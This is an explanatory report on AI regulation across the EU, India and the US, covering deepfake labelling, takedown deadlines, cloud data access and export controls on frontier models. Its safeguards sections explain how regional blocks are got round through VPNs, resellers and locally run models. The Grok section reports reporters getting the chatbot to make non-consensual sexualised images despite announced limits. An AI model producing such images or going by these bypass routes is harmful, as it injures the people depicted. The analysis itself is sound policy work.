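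The same think tank searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, though that figure includes search results that may never have led to an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had pages that put their biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. Pages with such links may contain nothing illegal until a visitor uses the tool, so the think tank wants the ban to cover these gateway sites too.

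### The American rules

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. The law contains no general duty to label AI images.

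California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January, and covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users an optional visible label and publish a free tool that checks whether their own system made a file. Violations cost $5,000 each per day.

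From January 2027, large online platforms in California will have to show users any provenance data they find in a file, meaning information about where the file came from, and may not knowingly remove that data. Requirements for camera and phone makers begin in 2028.

### One image under three sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2027 an advertising agency in Mumbai uses a popular American image generator to make a picture of a French footballer opening a shop the footballer has never visited. The footballer has agreed to the picture, and viewers could easily take it for a photograph. The agency posts it on a large social platform for customers in France, India and California.

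| | EU | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Machine-readable marks | Visible label, metadata and identifier | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, detection tool |
| Agency | Visible deepfake label | Declaration to the platform | No duty |
| Platform | No duty under Article 50 | Check the declaration and show a label | Show provenance data and preserve it |

The generator can meet all of these rules with one set of marks. It could print "AI-generated" on the picture and attach a signed record in the C2PA format, an open industry standard for provenance data. The record would contain the four items California requires, and its identifier would also meet India's requirement. An invisible watermark would be the second layer the EU code expects. The metadata should identify the generator but not the user, because California doesn't allow the public detection tool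 to reveal personal provenance data.

One metadata format can therefore work in all three places, but metadata alone would not satisfy the EU code. None of the three governments guarantees that it will accept a C2PA record, so companies still have to follow changes in each one's guidance.

A company could also legally apply one visible label everywhere, but this would go further than most of the rules require. In California, the user may decline the label. In the EU, a deployer can disclose a satirical deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work, while India's exemptions do not mention satire. A paid option to remove the visible label could be lawful in California and unlawful in India. Many companies will probably use the same hidden marks worldwide and turn the visible label on or off by country.

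Suppose a stranger uses another tool to turn the advertisement into a nude image and posts it. The footballer complains to the platform at 09:00 on a Monday. The platform has until 11:00 that day under India's rules and until 09:00 on Wednesday under the American ones. The EU sets no fixed deadline, which Shultz and colleagues criticise, but a platform that knows about illegal content must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. The platform can satisfy all three sets of rules by deleting the image everywhere by 11:00 on Monday.

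That approach would work poorly for a political video that an Indian official considers unlawful but that is legal elsewhere. The platform would normally hide such a video from viewers in India and leave it up for everyone else.

### How a regional safeguard works

A service might let users in some countries create images of real people in swimwear but refuse this in others. For each request, it first estimates the user's country by looking up the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that assigns ranges of addresses to countries. It may compare the result with the country on the account, the payment card or, if the user allows it, the phone's location.

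The software then looks up that country in a table of policy settings, which might include blocking swimwear edits or turning on the visible label. The company also needs a rule for conflicting evidence about a user's country, such as an Indian account on a Dutch connection. Applying the stricter setting is legally safer but will annoy some users who have done nothing wrong.

Next, a filter reads the text of the request and checks whether an uploaded photo seems to show a real person. Because users can describe a forbidden picture in innocent words, a second filter checks the finished image before anyone sees it. If the image passes, the software adds the label, metadata and watermark.

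Finally, the service records the estimated country, the settings it used, the decision and the image's identifier. The company can use this log to investigate a complaint or show a regulator that the safeguard worked. The log is personal data when it can be linked to a user, so in the EU the company must justify how much it keeps and for how long.

Forbidden requests can get through because of errors in the location check or in the filters. As an invented example, suppose users in restricted countries make 100,000 forbidden requests a day. If the location check wrongly places 1 percent of them elsewhere, 1,000 get through. If the filters miss 2 percent of the other 99,000, so do another 1,980. Applying the restriction worldwide would eliminate the location errors, but the filters would still let through about 2,000 images a day.

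### Where regional safeguards fail

The easiest way to get around a location check is to use a VPN, a service that sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country. The image generator then receives that computer's IP address instead of the user's. It can block known VPN addresses, but that would also block the many people who use VPNs for work or privacy.

The EU's new ban makes this a legal problem as well as a technical one. Adequate safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and users can turn on a VPN without modifying anything. A provider that blocked nude images of real people only for users who appeared to be in Europe would struggle to defend that choice.

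Services can apply the wrong region's settings to travellers whether they locate users by account country or by IP address. If a service uses the account's country, a Californian in Delhi will get the Californian settings even though the request comes from India. Using the IP address avoids this mistake, but the service may still misplace someone whose phone sends its data through the home network while roaming.

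When another company resells access through an API, the developer usually sees only the reseller's server, so a reseller in Virginia may serve customers in Mumbai without the developer knowing. The developer can require the reseller either to pass on each user's country or to apply that country's settings itself, but then depends on the reseller to do it properly.

Downloadable models have no such checkpoint. Anyone who runs a model on a home computer can delete the filters and the code that adds the marks, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The preamble to the EU ban allows for this by making the way the provider released the system a factor in judging corrective measures. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of these models more fully, though no rule for developers can fix copies that people already have.

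Labels can be lost without viewers noticing. A screenshot normally doesn't preserve the original file's metadata, and many platforms have removed metadata when compressing uploads. A watermark embedded in the image survives more of these changes, but heavy cropping or editing can damage it. A missing label or watermark is therefore poor evidence that an image is real.

Even a perfect location check shows only where the requester is, and the person in the picture and the audience may be somewhere else. A user in a country without restrictions could make a sexualised image of a Swedish politician and post it where anyone in Sweden can see it. To prevent that, the platform has to control who can see the image as well as who can make it.

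### Grok in January 2026

The clearest test of these methods came from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to a photo with a short request and have Grok edit it to undress the person shown. The edited images appeared publicly, often under the victim's own post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images, about 20,000 of them depicting child sexual abuse, according to Eunews. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number depicting child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the true numbers could be lower or higher.

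India reacted first. On 2 January MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images and warned that the platform could lose its safe harbour. Indian officials later said that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded by letter that xAI stop creating and distributing such images.

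X first limited image generation through its public Grok account to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not stop the abuse. On 14 January it announced that it would stop the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users worldwide. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where this was illegal.

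The worldwide restriction avoided the problems of estimating location. The regional restriction required X to decide which countries' laws forbade the images, and the announcement did not list those countries. The regional restriction also applied to Grok inside X before it applied to the separate Grok app, for which xAI promised similar measures.

Within days, Guardian reporters used the standalone version of Grok to turn photos of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and were able to post the videos on X.

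Reuters then ran a larger test. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all failed. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before.

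These tests are strong evidence that the chatbot's safeguards as a whole were weak. They are less informative about geoblocking, because a reporter in London who gets a forbidden image cannot tell whether the location check failed, the filter failed or X had decided that British law allowed the picture. The refusals by rival chatbots show that better filtering was technically possible at the time.

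Nearly a year later, the main EU case has not produced a decision. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In Vergnolle's view, X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. The AI Omnibus strengthens the practical case for this reading because it makes a platform's risk assessment the Commission's starting point for examining any AI built into the platform, which cannot work if the assessment omits the chatbot.

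The Commission had fined only two companies under the Digital Services Act by December 2026, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, just before the Grok scandal and for different violations.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January, and in the autumn it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. In the United States, xAI has sued to challenge Minnesota's ban on undressing software.

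The quickest changes came from public outrage and the threat of penalties. X changed Grok within two weeks of India's letter, before any authority had ruled that it broke the law. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced the law it already had. The ban does add coverage, because the Digital Services Act's risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and many undressing tools are small websites. But for X itself, a decision in the existing case would probably have done more than the ban.

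### Do three-hour deadlines remove too much?

The main objection to India's deadlines is that platforms will delete lawful content to be safe. A platform may lose its safe harbour if it leaves up an unlawful post, but deleting a lawful one usually does no more than annoy a user. With two or three hours to decide, it has little time to find someone who knows the language, the law and the context. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, quoted in Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*, calls the standard unrealistic and expects platforms to rely more on automated systems. Waghre also notes that the three-hour rule covers all unlawful content, so any excessive removal would affect ordinary journalism and political speech as well as deepfakes.

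The government mainly says it wants to limit how quickly harmful material spreads, since a fake nude can reach thousands of people long before a 36-hour deadline expires. In an August statement, it also said that large platforms must give users a way to appeal. These points are reasonable, but they do not directly address the risk of error. For example, if a platform wrongly removes a campaign video the day before an election, an appeal that succeeds a week after the vote does little to help the campaign.

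The government could better defend the three-hour deadline by noting that, under the rules, it starts only after a court or an authorised official has identified the content and given reasons. The platform therefore does not have to search for unlawful posts or judge each one from scratch. The risk is then that officials order the removal of too much content and platforms have no time to object. X challenged the SAHYOG portal on similar grounds, lost in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025 and appealed.

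This defence does not work for the two-hour deadline, because a private complaint can trigger the deadline and the platform must judge for itself. Nude images are often easy to judge, and the harm from delay is severe. Impersonation is harder to judge, because a politician could complain about a parody account and a moderator would have two hours to decide whether anyone might mistake it for the politician's own.

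## Where cloud data is kept and which governments can demand it

A chatbot's regional settings depend on where the user is, but other rules depend on where a cloud provider stores the user's conversations and which company controls them. A provider can meet a storage rule by putting servers in the required country, but another government, such as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, may still be able to order the company to hand over the data.

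### What a provider holds

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a model on an American cloud service to summarise patients' letters. The provider receives each prompt and generates the output, and it may keep both for some weeks to check for misuse. It also logs who sent each request, when and from which IP address. If the hospital has fine-tuned the model, the provider stores the training examples and the adjusted weights, which can reproduce details from those examples. The provider also manages the encryption keys by default. If another developer made the model, the provider may hold that model's original weights too, which the hospital doesn't normally see.

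Deleting prompts prevents a government from obtaining them later, but it does not protect against an order to record future prompts.

### American orders and European limits

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of prompts. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States can also come under American jurisdiction, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes the Act as applying to companies incorporated there.

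Legal experts at the University of Cologne concluded that the Act covers data in EU data centres, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. Microsoft has accepted this. Its legal director in France told a Senate inquiry in June 2025 (Tech Times wrongly calls it a court) that the company could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities, though this had not happened so far.

EU law restricts the disclosure of cloud data to foreign governments. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not rule out transfers on other legal grounds. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining this data where that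 would conflict with EU or national law.

### One warrant for a German firm's prompts

In a hypothetical case, an American prosecutor investigating bribery gets a warrant for six months of a German engineering firm's prompts. The firm uses a model on an American provider's servers in Frankfurt and has chosen to save its conversations.

The provider first checks what it can produce. If only the firm holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require it to be able to decrypt them. If the provider can decrypt the files, it can ask the prosecutor to approach the firm directly, which Justice Department guidance has recommended for business customers since 2017. A prosecutor who suspects the firm will probably refuse. The provider may also tell the firm about the warrant, unless a court has ordered secrecy.

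The provider can then go to court. The CLOUD Act created a motion for cases where disclosure would break foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019 without result. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the foreign country's interests against the importance of the evidence and considers whether it could be obtained another way. American courts have long held that a foreign ban on disclosure does not by itself excuse a company, so the provider could well lose.

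In Germany, the provider may process the firm's personal data only on the firm's instructions or as EU or national law requires, and an American warrant meets neither condition. The GDPR allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but European regulators read this exception narrowly. The safest course is to ask the prosecutor to send the request to the German authorities under the mutual legal assistance treaty. The authorities can then order the disclosure under German law, although this often takes months.

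If a US judge won't delay an order to hand over data protected by the GDPR, the cloud provider has to choose between being held in contempt of court for refusing and risking a fine under that law of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for complying. This is the clearest conflict among the rules that apply to AI companies.

The conflict is weaker for prompts that contain only technical drawings. Without a treaty, the Data Act permits disclosure if the foreign system requires a specific and proportionate order, lets a court review objections and allows that court to consider interests protected by EU law. An American warrant may well meet these conditions. But most business prompts mix technical material with names and email addresses, so the provider would have to separate the two or apply the stricter rule for personal data to everything.

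Such cases seem to be rare. Amazon said in 2025 that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. But a hospital or ministry may reasonably care that the legal power exists, as well as how often it has been used.

Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has also let judges in one member state order providers that serve the EU to produce data, wherever they store it. American law generally forbids US providers from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A Paris judge's order for prompts stored in Oregon could therefore require a US provider to break American law.

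### The EU-US data framework

The Data Privacy Framework of 2023 allows companies in the EU to send personal data to participating American companies without setting up other safeguards. It does not cover transfers to prosecutors. A provider could argue that the framework lets it send the German firm's prompts to its American parent, which could then answer the warrant. European regulators would probably resist that argument because it would leave Article 48 with very little effect.

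The EU-US Data Privacy Framework is still in force. The EU's top court struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, but the lower General Court upheld this one in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed. The appeal was still pending on 19 November, when more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

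The American safeguards behind the EU-US Data Privacy Framework have become weaker. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed three of the five members of the board that oversees surveillance safeguards, leaving it without a quorum (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). The framework also relies on the FTC's independence, but the US Supreme Court has since upheld the dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb treats this decision as fatal to the framework. At a conference Duball covered, a Commission official said the ruling mainly affects the framework's commercial side, not government access. noyb's title is premature because the framework binds regulators until the Commission or a court ends it, but the ruling gives the next challenger a stronger case.

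If the court struck down the framework, companies could use standard contract clauses instead. But these clauses cannot bind American intelligence agencies, so companies would still have to assess the surveillance law that led the court to invalidate the earlier frameworks.

### What has to stay in India

India does not require all personal data to stay in the country. Its requirements depend on the type of data and the industry, and several have not yet taken effect.

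| Rule | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Keep system logs for 180 days | In force |
| Central bank's payment-data rule, 2018 | Store complete payment records only in India | In force |
| Securities regulator's cloud framework, 2023 | Brokers, exchanges and others keep and process data in India | In force |
| Data protection Act, 2023 | Government may bar transfers to named countries | Starts May 2027 |
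| Data protection rules, 2025 | Government may set conditions for giving data to foreign states | Starts May 2027 |
| The same rules, for companies the government designates as significant | Keep data in India if the government specifies it | Starts May 2027 |

Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the 180-day rule as a duty to keep logs locally. The directions do refer to Indian jurisdiction, but CERT-In, in its published answers to companies' questions, accepts storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time. A company can avoid an argument over this during an investigation by keeping a copy in India. Cloud providers must also keep customers' registration details for five years after an account closes.

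In June 2026, CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* advised cloud providers to keep login, administrator and cloud logs securely. The guidelines mostly use "should" and don't specify how long or where to keep the logs, so they add little to the binding rule.

The payment rule is stricter. A company may process an Indian payment abroad but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India, normally within a day. If its staff paste transaction records into a chatbot hosted in Ireland, the saved conversation could break the rule. The central bank's outsourcing rules also require banks' cloud contracts to provide for storage in India where another rule requires it.

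India's power to set conditions on giving data to foreign states could become its version of Article 48 of the GDPR. If the government required its permission for such disclosures, an American warrant for an Indian user's prompts could create the same conflict as the one in Frankfurt. India's own powers to demand data are broad. Under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, a senior official can order a company to intercept or decrypt data without a judge's approval.

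Indian officials also worry about ordinary commercial use. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, warned in October that proprietary models carry "the risk of data transfer" and may learn from Indian users' inputs, according to Financial Express. Data is transferred whenever a prompt goes to a server abroad. Whether a model is trained on those prompts depends on the contract, and the main business services promise not to do so by default. The government is now turning to open-weight models, which an Indian company can download and run on its own machines.

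### Keeping logs and promising deletion

Some providers offer business customers "zero data retention", meaning that they delete prompts and outputs once the model has answered. A provider can do this and still comply with CERT-In's 180-day rule if it logs who connected and when, but not what they wrote. Customers should still check what "zero" covers, since those logs can show that a lawyer used a model late on the night before a merger.

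From May 2027, India's data-protection rules will require a company to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. On a plain reading, this covers personal details in a prompt. The duty falls on the company that decides how the data is used. A lab with a consumer chatbot could therefore no longer promise Indian users immediate deletion. A cloud provider could still delete a bank's prompts if the bank kept its own copy.

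The GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and an Indian retention rule does not by itself justify keeping Europeans' data. A company can obey both by separating its Indian and European records. From December 2027, the EU will also generally require companies using high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

Courts can also override a deletion promise. In May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not affect business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve.

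### What the technical answers protect against

Cloud providers sell several forms of protection, and customers often combine them.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In-country storage | Breaking a local storage rule | Processing abroad; orders to a foreign parent |
| In-country inference | Prompts leaving the country while the model answers | Orders to a foreign parent; remote access by staff abroad |
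| Customer-held keys | The provider reading stored files | The provider seeing prompts while the model runs |
| Confidential computing | The provider's staff reading data in use | Hardware flaws; anything the service saves unprotected |
| Separate legal entity | Orders to a foreign company, if it has no real control | Local orders; dependence on foreign software |

Customer-held encryption keys work well for an archive that nobody needs to read on the server. But a model cannot process encrypted prompts at a practical speed, so the service has to decrypt each one first. This puts the readable text in the provider's memory, even if the customer withdraws the key a minute later.

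Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the prompt in a protected area of memory that the provider's administrators cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the program running in that protected area. If the provider added code to copy prompts, the statement should change and the customer's software should refuse to connect. The customer still has to trust the chip maker, and somebody has to inspect the approved program to make sure it does not save prompts elsewhere.

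The main American "sovereign" clouds differ in who owns them. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with data centres in Brandenburg and a German operating company. According to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, the service keeps customers' data in the region and separate from Amazon's other clouds. But Amazon still owns the German company, so an American court could find that Amazon controls the data.

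Google and Microsoft offer something similar under their own names and license technology to European operators. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. A US warrant served on Google should have much less effect on S3NS, because Google does not hold the data. S3NS would still have a problem if the US government stopped Google from supplying updates.

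### How long new models take to arrive

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in India and the EU, so in-country storage is easy to buy. In-country inference is harder to get because the newest models need scarce chips, which providers usually install in a few places first.

A cloud provider may list a model in one region but run it in another. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to many developers' models, can pass a request sent to Mumbai to another region with spare capacity. Customers can often limit this routing to a group of regions, such as those in the EU, or allow it worldwide. The time between a model's general release and the day a customer can run it entirely in their own country is a better measure of access than a regional listing.

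Microsoft began selling its Copilot office assistant to large companies in November 2023 but promised in-country processing for India only by the end of 2025, about two years later. Google announced processing in India for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its smaller models, in July 2025, about a month after the model's general release.

In January 2026, Microsoft brought Anthropic's models in Copilot under its own contract terms. It excluded them from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, and switched them off by default for EU customers. The AI Act did not forbid these models, but a European bank with a strict policy on data location still could not use them. A model that is legal to sell may therefore be unavailable to regulated customers.

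### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four levels of independence from foreign governments. The three largest providers, all non-European, hold over 70 percent of the EU market, according to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The proposal's definition of cloud services includes remotely hosted AI systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), so it also matters to AI labs.

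The conditions below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Digital Magazin gives the expected shares for the first three levels, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives the figure for the last level as a share of public services.

| Level | Main conditions | Expected share of public-sector use |
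|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; servers and data there | 70 percent |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; outside audit; safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | 20 percent |
| 3 | EU control, with an exception for approved countries; staff are EU citizens | 9 percent |
| 4 | EU control without exception, including over software | 1 percent |

At level 2 and above, a provider could not let foreign-operated AI systems train on data generated by the service. Public buyers would also have to award bidders some points for their contribution to European technology, with a suggested maximum of 15 out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

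Tech Times describes only levels 3 and 4 as closed to American companies, but level 2 could also be difficult because a foreign-owned provider would have to show that its measures *prevent* foreign access to customer data. An auditor might accept strong encryption and confidential computing as sufficient, or might reject an American provider because its parent could still face a valid warrant. Mondaq expects companies with European sovereign structures to reach level 2 and possibly level 3.

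Level 3 looks out of reach for American cloud providers under current American law. Article 18 would let the Commission approve a foreign country only if, among other conditions, that country cannot force providers to disrupt services or apply sanctions that EU law does not recognise. American sanctions law imposes such requirements. Tech Times reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the US government imposed sanctions, although Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that the US government's suspension of a leading AI model nine days after the proposal gave supporters another example.

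Even level 1 could be hard for an Indian-owned provider to meet. It excludes companies whose home country requires them to report software vulnerabilities to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. CERT-In's June guidelines ask for immediate notice of serious vulnerabilities, so the provider would have to convince a European authority that the guidelines are only advice.

### Objections to the proposal

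The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposal discriminatory (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The association says Article 18 sets an "impossible standard" that the EU itself does not meet, and that member states would apply the levels in 27 different ways. It wants technical security tests to replace rules about a company's origin.

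The complaint about Article 18 is partly justified, since the EU also imposes sanctions and now orders providers to produce data stored abroad. But technical tests would solve only part of the problem, because encryption can stop a provider from reading a ministry's files but cannot keep the service running if the provider's home government orders it to stop. The association's claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is exaggerated, because level 1 would remain open to American companies and covers most of the expected use.

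The association also funded a study that estimated CADA would cost €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. ITPro reports that most of the difference comes from rewriting software and from effects on private companies, so the €115 billion estimate depends heavily on how far the rules spread beyond government.

Other critics think the proposal would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) say they think it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. The Commission's estimates support this criticism. If 70 percent of public-sector use needs only level 1, American companies can keep most of it by running services from European data centres.

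The European Parliament's lead negotiators want to go further, with a November draft that would require private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. It would also set a common EU list, with tax records at level 3 and classified information at level 4, and cut the time for leaving an unsuitable provider from 12 months to six. The member states' draft instead excludes defence and national security from the law, which would remove some of the contracts for which the strictest levels make most sense.

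Mondaq reports that the EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027. Under the Commission's text, governments would then have a year to assess their risks and up to another year to change providers, so the last ministries would have until about the end of 2029.

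## US export controls on models and remote computing

Europeans who want a sovereign cloud fear that the US government could cut off a service they depend on. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all users, including those in the United States, for more than two weeks. In November, the US government also made data centres abroad responsible for who rents their most powerful chips.

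### When remote use counts as an export

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Its regulations are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country.

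US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague, for example, that counts as an export to India. The country is normally the one where the colleague most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. In unclear cases the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at the person's family, work and financial ties.

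For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote use of a computer as an export. It told a company in 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (BIS, 2009). The provider therefore did not need to ask about customers' nationality, although it could not knowingly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. A 2011 opinion, which DeButts (2014) summarises, added that a foreign administrator who maintains a provider's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' files. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (BIS, 2014) found "no export of software" when a foreign customer runs a program in the cloud without downloading it.

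Under the 2014 opinion, there may still be an export of *technology*, because the server sends processed data back to the user. That hardly matters for an online spreadsheet, but a model that can write working attack code might send back something the regulations control. The government therefore has a better argument for controlling access to some models than for controlling access to ordinary cloud software.

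### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before releasing models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

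Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, under the department's export powers, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both products use the same underlying model. Fable was on general sale with strong safeguards, while selected organisations could use Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted. The government feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking.

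The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence and that other public models had the same capability. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but the government did not publish a technical assessment to compare with it.

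On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said the list consisted of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

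Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

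OpenAI avoided a shutdown by limiting its launch. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," wrote Sam Altman, its chief executive. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product, which is easier to plan around than losing one they already relied on.

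BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Pre-release review is still legally voluntary, but a lab that refuses it now takes a larger commercial risk, as the companies that signed the White House Accord in September knew.

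### The government's legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was the department's power under the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

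Both grounds depend on access to a model being an export, which the three opinions appear to contradict. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had all of that power. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify that other item in his letter.

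The procedure also drew objections from four members of the House, two from each party. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters do not require one. Kessler also said the government assesses frontier models itself, through a centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

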